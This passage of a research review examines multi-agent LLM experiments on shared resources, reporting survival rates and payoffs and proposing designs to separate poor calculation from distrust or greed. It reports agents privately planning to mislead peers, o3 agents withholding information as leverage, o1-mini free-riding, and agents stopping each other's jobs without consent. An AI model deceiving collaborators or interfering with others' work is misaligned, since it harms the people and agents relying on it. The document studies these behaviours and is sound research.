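| Pollution | 40% → 0% | 9.2 → 3.4 | 90.5% → 42.7% |
| Average | 53.3% → 33.3% | 9.3 → 6.6 | 94.4% → 71.7% |

The drop in the average survival rate means that five of 15 runs reached month 12 instead of eight, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The pasture results are better evidence of harm. The published average and spread of survival times there are possible only if three groups collapsed in month four and two in month five. All five groups were therefore intact when the newcomer arrived and had collapsed by its second harvest.

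In the pollution scenario, the newcomer can't have caused every collapse. Only two sets of survival times fit the average and spread, and in both, at least two groups ran out of clean water by month three, before the newcomer had made any widgets.

The comparison also changes more than the newcomer's motive. Piatti and colleagues told the four original agents that they cared about their village and its people, which the standard prompt doesn't do. Four agents can safely take 12.5 tons each from a full lake, so they have to cut back when anyone joins, even if the newcomer is considerate. A control group with a well-meaning newcomer would show how much of the damage came from selfishness.

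The published totals are harder to use because the appendix table has the wrong baseline for the fishery. Its "default" row gives an average gain of 108.8 tons, an efficiency of 90.7% and an over-usage of 0.51%. Those are GPT-4-turbo's scores, although the text names GPT-4o, whose agents averaged 71.4 tons. In the table, the newcomer therefore appears to have lowered the average gain to 81 tons, but the GPT-4o baseline suggests that the gain rose. The averages in the main text do use GPT-4o's figures.

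Even with the right baseline, the totals may not be comparable. The newcomer's pasture groups have an average gain of 11.5 per agent, or about 58 hectares for the group, which is too little to use up 100 hectares of grass. The program probably left the first three months out of the totals. If it did, the reported fall in average gain across the three scenarios, from 66.0 to 34.8, exaggerates the damage.

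In the fishery, the original agents sometimes persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Piatti and colleagues quote an exchange in which Luke, the newcomer, has caught 40 tons and the other four have caught 40 between them. John asks him to consider a different strategy. Luke admits he was after immediate returns and offers to discuss a more balanced plan. In a run they chart, the newcomer makes one large catch in month four and smaller ones afterward.

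The newcomer's instructions never changed, so it may have learned from the discussion that restraint would earn more. The model's general tendency to be agreeable could also have outweighed the prompt. Either way, the newcomer seems to have done well. An equality score of 85.8% is consistent with the newcomer catching about twice as much as each of the others. If a greedy agent succeeds, we should expect the lake to survive and the catches to be unequal.

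### An agent with antisocial training

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed an agent's disposition through training instead of a prompt. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, policy briefs and similar documents about the people who use chatbots. One copy was trained on documents that described most users as wanting to exploit others, and another on documents that described most as wanting to help others. They then placed one trained agent with four reference agents in a commons simulation lasting up to 12 months.

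None of the 15 groups with the antisocial agent reached month 12, compared with 14 of the 15 with the prosocial agent. In every run, the antisocial agent privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. This looks more like greed than fear, because a false promise is more useful to an agent that expects the others to hold back in response than to one that expects everyone to grab.

But the training also changed what the models expected of people. Kumar and colleagues had them play a trust game, in which a player can send up to $10 to someone else, the amount triples, and the recipient may return some of it. The antisocial models expected less money back than the prosocial ones did. On average, the antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person with a long record of returning very little, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. A purely greedy player would have kept its money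 in both cases, so the training seems to have made the models distrustful of people or hostile to them. Either could have contributed to the collapses.

### Groups that took too little

GPT-4o's fishery groups survived every standard run, catching 59% of the sustainable harvest. Each agent caught about 6 tons a month when it could safely have caught 10, and so gave up about $49,000 over the year, which a greedy agent that knew the limit would not have done.

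A low total catch isn't always a sign of restraint, because a group that overfishes early and then harvests at the threshold of a depleted lake will also collect little. But in these runs almost no catch exceeded the threshold, so the lake must have stayed nearly full. Claude-3 Opus's fishery agents averaged a similar amount per month but overfished more often, so their low catch is weaker evidence of restraint.

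Agents also argued for limits that were stricter than necessary. In the exchange from the standard fishery, Kate proposed a collective limit of 40 tons, which would have reduced each agent's catch by 2 tons a month. The GPT-4-turbo agents that argued for caution seem to have intended to follow the limits they proposed. In the fishery, their catches were nearly equal and almost never too large.

Catching too little doesn't prove that the agents cared about one another, because a selfish agent that is unsure of the safe limit also has reason to leave a margin. Once GPT-4o's agents learned from the universalization hint that 10 tons was safe, they took nearly all of it. They apparently wanted the income and had been unsure of the limit.

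Evidence from groups that survived can't rule out greed in groups that collapsed, but the same model's groups often survived in one scenario and collapsed in another. GPT-4o's agents left fish uncaught in the lake, yet four of their five pasture groups collapsed. The contrast is sharper for Llama-3-70B, which could calculate the threshold in every scenario, but the hint prevented collapse only in the lake and the river. Knowing the limit and ignoring it comes close to greed as defined above, but a general desire for income should affect all three scenarios, not just the pasture.

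### Selfish and altruistic instructions

Several experiments have varied agents' motives to see whether their harvests change. In Gupta and colleagues' slow-growing fishery, altruistic instructions helped only the larger models. Groups could therefore collapse without selfishness, but motive does seem to matter once a model can act on it competently.

Agents in that fishery can also learn to take large harvests by copying one another. They see what a few randomly chosen peers did and how well it worked, but not the growth rule. An agent could raise its harvest because a successful peer took more, without giving the group's welfare any less weight. If this copying spread, it would look like growing greed.

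The competitive leaders and the votes on self-removal described earlier show that prompts can make agents more or less selfish. But these results don't show how selfish a model is when no prompt assigns it a selfish role.

The energy-reserve experiment is more natural because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each household an individual goal instead of a selfish role. Patient selfish households in their benchmark preserved the reserve, so the individual goal alone doesn't explain the depletion. The agents also wrote a short justification for every decision, which researchers could sort by motive, as a 2025 study did for a related game.

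Impatience may be partly a failure to think ahead. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites work by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a common pool better than agents that made short-sighted choices. If a reminder to look ahead is enough to change an agent's harvest, the agent probably valued its later income but hadn't considered it.

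### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, provide the strongest evidence of self-interest without a selfish prompt. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which they pay into a common project instead of taking from a common stock. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the members, so an agent that contributes c tokens in a group of N earns

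(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions)/N.

If all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each agent earns more in a given round by contributing nothing.

Before contributing, agents choose between two groups. In one, members can spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward adds one to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on a punishment removes three. Agents can't talk, and their labels change every round. The prompt sets no explicit goal such as maximizing income or helping the group.

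The table gives the average contribution and the share of decisions in which an agent free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% |
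| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can lead models to make choices that benefit the individual but harm the group. Their o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, about the same as the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while GPT-4o agents earned 48.1.

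The table is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because all the reasoning models come from OpenAI and differ from the conventional models in more than their reasoning training. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although free-riding was also highest at high effort. The high-effort and o1-preview results come from a single run each, while the other results are averages of five runs.

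### The reasons agents gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked for a written justification with every decision and used GPT-4o to sort the answers into 15 types. They compared four conventional models, whose cooperation held up or grew, with o1-mini, whose cooperation broke down. Cooperation appeared as a reason in 91.5% of the conventional models' justifications for how much to contribute, and in 28.1% of o1-mini's. Free-riding appeared as a reason in 0.1% of the conventional models' justifications and 28.3% of o1-mini's.

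The conventional models cited payoffs or other economic reasons in 86% of their justifications and o1-mini did so in 92%, a difference within the margin of error. How often a model cited these reasons therefore doesn't distinguish the cooperators from the free riders.

Two sample answers suggest why some agents contribute and others don't. A Llama-3.3-70B agent contributed all 20 tokens because this would increase the project's earnings and, "by extension, my own payoff". That is false within a single round, since the agent gets back less than a quarter of each token, but it also hoped to earn rewards and influence the others. An o1-mini agent noted that others had been contributing about 10 tokens and concluded that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for the round. It understood the rules, expected the others to contribute and took advantage of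 that, which is closer to greed than anything Piatti and colleagues report from their standard runs.

These justifications may not reveal why a model acted as it did. The prompt for choosing a group asks for "the best strategy", which a model could take to mean the most profitable one. The game is also a textbook example with a well-known selfish solution, so o1-mini may have been solving it as an exercise. When the researchers retold the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, though they ran this version only once. Changing the payoffs had less effect on the overall pattern. o1-mini kept free-riding even when a higher multiplier of 2.5 made cooperation more valuable to the group. A selfish agent would do the same, because in a group of seven each token still returned only 0.36 to its contributor.

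### How far the result carries over to a commons

In the public goods game, free-riding doesn't destroy the source of income. Each agent receives another 20 tokens every round even if it contributes nothing, so seven free riders can keep earning a modest income indefinitely. If the five agents in GovSim catch all the fish in the first month, they have no income from the second month on. A selfish agent that plans well would therefore free-ride in the public goods game but conserve the fish in GovSim, if it expected the others to conserve them too.

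The public goods game and GovSim are more alike for an agent that plans only one round ahead. An agent that leaves a ton of fish in a depleted lake immediately gets back only 0.4 tons, and an agent that contributes a token also gets back less than it gave up. An agent that free-rides because it considers only the current round would also overfish, so predicting o1-mini's behavior in GovSim from the public goods result requires knowing how far ahead it plans.

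Reasoning models have generally done well in the commons experiments described earlier, with exceptions such as o4-mini. Skill at working out their own advantage could explain both these results and those from the public goods game, because an agent gains from restraint in a healthy commons and from free-riding in the public goods game. If so, the models' restraint depends on the incentives, and they could overfish when the fish regrow slowly or when they know which month is the last.

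## Which experiments can tell inability from unwillingness?

An experiment can tell inability from unwillingness if it removes one possible cause of collapse and leaves the others in place. An agent with a lake to itself, for example, has no rivals to distrust or exploit. If it still empties the lake, it either can't work out the safe catch or cares too little about later income. No published commons study appears to have run a full set of such tests, but two experiments on other kinds of shared work show how to design them.

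### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each of the three explanations predicts for five changes to the standard fishery. These predictions follow from the rules of the game and are not published results.

| Change | Poor calculation | Misjudging the others | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish regrow more slowly | More collapses, because agents don't cut their catches enough | More collapses, because sharing now requires more trust | More collapses, because grabbing pays better |
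| The lake starts with fewer fish | Agents take what would suit a full lake, or never let the stock recover | Agents don't let the stock recover, because they expect the others to fish | Little change |
| One agent controls the whole lake | Collapses continue | Collapses stop | Collapses stop, unless the agent is also impatient |
| The prompt states the safe catch | Collapses stop | Little change, if the agent doubts that the others will follow it | Little change |
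| The other four always take 10 tons, and the agent knows it | The agent may still take too much | The agent takes 10 tons | The agent takes more than 10 tons if that pays |

All three explanations predict more collapses when regrowth slows, so slowing it can't distinguish between them. Giving one agent the whole lake is more useful because it separates poor calculation from the other two.

It works best to state the safe catch as a plain number, since the universalization hint adds a moral appeal. Researchers could give the number to Luke alone in some runs, and in others give it to all five agents and tell them that everyone has it. If Luke's only problem was not knowing the number, he should take 10 tons in both cases. If he doubted the others, he should cut his catch only when he knows they have the number too.

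In the last row of the table, if the other four agents take 10 tons whatever happens, a patient greedy agent will also take 10, because an extra ton taken now would leave it two fewer tons next month. The prompt could expose greed by stating that each month has only a 70% chance of being followed by another. Taking 10 tons a month then yields 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 tons on average, while emptying the lake at once yields 60. A selfish agent that understands this will ask for everything, but one that cares about the others will still take 10.

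### The signature of a memorized answer

GovSim's rules and results are public, so a model may have learned that the answer is 10 tons. The next table shows what happens if all five agents take 10 tons every month without calculating anything.

| Regeneration factor g | Stock at the start of each month, in tons | Result | Safe catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100, 100, 100, ... | Survives | 12 |
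| 2 | 100, 100, 100, ... | Survives | 10 |
| 1.9 | 100, 95, 85.5, 67.5, 33.2 | Empty in month 5 | 9.5 |
| 1.8 | 100, 90, 72, 39.6 | Empty in month 4 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 100, 75, 37.5 | Empty in month 3 | 6.7 |

Agents that calculate the safe catch would cut their catches to match the last column, and their lake would last all year at every value of g. At g = 2 they take the same amount as agents with a memorized answer, so no number of runs at that setting could tell the two apart. Varying g can distinguish them because only the agents that calculate would adjust their catch.

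The first month's catch is the best evidence. After that, agents can see the stock shrinking and discuss it, so even a group that started from a memorized answer might correct itself. Settings of g above 2 are also useful, because an agent with a memorized answer takes too little at g = 2.5 and too much at g = 1.5, whereas greed explains only taking too much.

A model might also have memorized a rule, such as "take half". If five agents split half the stock equally each month, the stock is multiplied by g/2 every month. Ignoring rounding, the lake still holds 31 tons at the start of month 12 when g = 1.8, and the run counts as a survival. When g = 1.5, the group lasts 11 months. Judged by survival time, this rule would therefore look like competent management at mild settings, although the group overfishes every month.

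Researchers can also test for a memorized number by shrinking the lake and keeping g the same. In an 80-ton lake where the fish still double, the safe catch is 8 tons per agent, and five agents that take 10 tons each empty the lake in month three. Agents still find the safe catch by halving the stock and dividing by five. The temptation to overfish is also unchanged, since an agent that takes all the fish the others leave still gets six months' worth of safe catches at once. A group that manages the 100-ton lake perfectly but empties the 80-ton lake by taking 10 tons each has probably memorized 10 tons as the safe catch.

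### Harder arithmetic or stronger temptation

A sweep over the regeneration factor g is better at ruling out a memorized answer than at explaining a collapse, because lowering g changes both the calculation and the incentive to share. At g = 2, an agent only has to halve the stock. At g = 1.5, it has to work out that two-thirds of the fish must stay, which is a less familiar calculation. The lowest discount factor at which sharing benefits an agent also rises from 0.83 to 0.91. If groups survive at g = 2 and collapse at g = 1.5, either change could be responsible.

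Pairs of conditions can separate them by changing one and holding the other fixed.

| Conditions to compare | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fish double each month, or grow by 19% a week for four weeks | Difficulty of the calculation | Monthly growth, and so the temptation |
| A 95% or a 70% chance of another month, both at g = 2 | Temptation | The safe catch |
| A 120-ton lake at g = 2 or g = 1.2, with the safe catch of 12 or 4 tons stated | Temptation | No calculation is needed |

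In the first pair, 19% weekly growth compounds to almost exactly a doubling over four weeks, so more collapses with the weekly wording would point to inability.

In the second pair, by contrast, a selfish agent does better by sharing at 95% but not at 70%. If agents take much more at 70%, they understand their incentives and act on them. If their catches don't change, the result is harder to interpret, because both a generous agent and one that can't work out the incentive would ignore the new odds.

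Agents could fail the third pair out of distrust as well as greed, because sharing depends more on trust when growth is slow. Running the pair with four scripted agents, and stating their catches in the prompt, would remove the doubt about what the others will do.

A fuller design would run the whole sweep twice, once with the safe catch stated and once without. The gap between the two curves at each g would show how much of the failure comes from not knowing the safe catch. Any decline that remains when agents are given this number must have another cause.

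Changing agents' dispositions along with the growth rate can also help tell overfishing from too much restraint. In Gupta and colleagues' fast-growing fishery, some altruistic groups of smaller models starved, while selfish groups of the same models often survived longer.

### Automating half of the task

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, separated competence from cooperation in a game where agents lose nothing by helping others. Ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information are spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what, so an agent can ask the right colleague.

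Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Only the agent that completes a task earns revenue, so a selfish agent would be indifferent to helping. But every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximize the company's total revenue and to cooperate, so sharing is the right choice. A simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues use that figure as the ceiling.

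They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program sends all the requests, a group should fall short mainly because its agents fail to share. When the program answers all the requests truthfully, any shortfall must come from agents asking badly or failing to submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs. The last two columns show results for two of the remedies, tested in the normal game.

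| Model | Normal game | Program sends requests | Program answers requests | With explicit instructions | With a bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
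| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did poorly in the normal game, but for different reasons, which a single overall score would not have shown. o3 came close to the ceiling when its requests were answered, so it could do the work. Flash came close when the program sent the requests, so its agents shared willingly but were bad at asking.

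The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. In 39% of them, the agent wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote anything of this kind. Since o3's agents gained nothing by withholding, this was unwillingness without a material motive. They seem to have mistaken the game for a negotiation.

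Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini among the models that fail to cooperate, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over the requests. Having less to do should not lower the score of a willing or an unwilling agent, so the automation must have added a difficulty of its own. The number of messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, and the agents may have lost track. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with 95% in the normal game. Poor execution therefore lowered the score in the condition that was supposed to isolate cooperation. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained language about withholding or leverage, even in runs where its groups completed few tasks.

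The interventions that helped each model roughly match its diagnosed problem, with exceptions. The bonus of $1,000 for each piece an agent shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. The explicit instructions told agents to request everything they needed, send information when asked and submit as soon as they could. They nearly doubled the output of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One exception is GPT-5-mini, which clearly failed to share but improved more with the instructions than with the bonus. The instructions also tell agents to share on request, so they don't address competence alone.

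A third remedy hid the other agents' revenue, along with public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. It raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from 12 tasks to 25 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average by 15%. Because the remedy removed several things at once, these changes could be due to less rivalry or to a shorter prompt.

The same division would work in a fishery. In one condition, agents would only calculate: each would propose a limit for the group, and the program would enforce the median and share out the catch equally. In the other, the program would calculate the limit and the agents would choose their own catches. Groups that overfish only in the first condition can't calculate the limit, and groups that overfish only in the second are greedy or distrustful. The o3-mini result suggests checking that neither condition produces worse results than the ordinary game.

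### One agent for everyone

Putting a single agent in charge removes rivalry without changing the model. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that serves every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios are built around four shared resources. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, that is too small for all their jobs. In the others, users share a fully booked clinic calendar, a queue for merging code before a software release, or a group order or booking.

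The table gives results for two models. The budget and merge-queue scores are percentages of the best possible outcome. The clinic score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one.

| Resource | Claude Opus 5, one agent | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
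| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

These teams could exchange messages. On the token budget, teams without messaging reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the group-order and booking scenarios, one user made a specific request, and the single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

Testing a single agent makes it possible to divide the failure into parts. On the token budget, a single Opus 5 agent with no rivals fell 36 percentage points short of the best outcome, and distrust and competition can't explain that gap. Splitting the work among several agents added another 34 points to the shortfall.

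That second loss still doesn't measure greed, because a single agent starts with every user's request, while each team member starts with only its own user's. As the token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%, and agents that do nothing aren't grabbing the resource. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank each other's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

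The remedies also suggest that unwillingness was not the main problem, because the agents did better once they were told what the group needed. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With this leader, the Claude teams did better than the single agent in the groups of four and eight users. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%.

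In Anthropic's research on simulated consulting and software teams, groups with a common goal produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent, so having several agents isn't always a handicap. The agents' goals and what each agent knows may matter more than the number of agents.

None of the resources in *Worse Together* regrow, so the agents have no sustainable yield to calculate and no reason to leave anything behind. The paper's numbers therefore don't apply to a fishery, but its single-agent control could be used in one. On GovSim's lake, one agent could set the catches of all five boats and would still have to divide the yield by five.

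If that agent keeps the lake full and a group of five copies empties it, the model can do the calculation, and the group fails because control is divided. Another condition could keep five separate agents but tell each to maximize the group's total income. If the lake still collapsed, that would point to distrust or poor coordination, whereas an end to the collapses would point to self-interest. Because the instruction's wording also encourages cooperation, a control prompt should mention the group without changing the goal.

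### Threats to validity

Even well-chosen pairs need enough runs. With five runs per condition, the usual number in GovSim studies, two conditions differ significantly only if their numbers of surviving runs differ by at least four, such as five against one. Detecting a fall in survival from 90% to 50% with reasonable confidence takes 20 to 25 runs per condition. Testing whether stating the safe catch helps more at one growth rate than at another takes about twice as many runs per condition, because it compares two differences.

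More runs at temperature zero may only repeat the same choices. Varying the names, wording and starting numbers would test more than a new random seed. Token use limits how many runs are practical in elaborate environments. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each condition 20 times per scenario, and a single pass through all their conditions uses about 5.4 billion tokens, far more than GovSim needs.

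Identical copies in a group magnify errors. Suppose each of five agents typically misses the safe catch by 2 tons. The group's total is typically off by about 4.5 tons if the errors are independent, because some cancel, but by 10 tons if all five agents make the same error. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that simulated players varied less than people in a cooperation experiment, for both Llama 4 and Qwen3-32B. A collapse in a group of copies may therefore reflect one small shared mistake. Placing a single test agent among scripted ones shows what that agent does on its own.

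Whole units cause a different problem at low growth rates. At g = 1.5, five agents that round their shares up to 7 tons eventually empty the lake. Three of them could take 7 tons if the other two accept 6, but the experiment would then test bargaining instead of arithmetic. A 120-ton lake avoids this because the equal shares are whole tons. They are 4, 8, 12 and 16 tons at g = 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, so none matches the familiar 10.

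Researchers also have to decide what to tell agents about the end of the run. The prompts in Yadav and colleagues' game show the current round and the total, which does little harm because agents lose nothing by sharing, even in the last round. In GovSim, agents aren't told which month is last, so two models with the same motives may behave differently because they make different guesses about when the run will end. Stating the chance of another month gives them the same expectation. Runs then vary in length, but first-month catches remain comparable.

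Finally, some scores change across a sweep even when behavior doesn't. Efficiency changes because Piatti and colleagues divide by a threshold that shrinks as g falls. Over-usage, measured against an equal share, jumps from 0% at g = 2 to 100% at g = 1.9 for an agent that takes 10 tons from a full lake each time. It also scores an agent that exceeds its share by half a ton the same as one that asks for the whole lake. Dividing each catch by the safe catch avoids both problems. For the agent that always takes 10 tons, the first-month ratio is 1.0 at g = 2, about 1.06 at g = 1.9 and 1.5 at g = 1.5.
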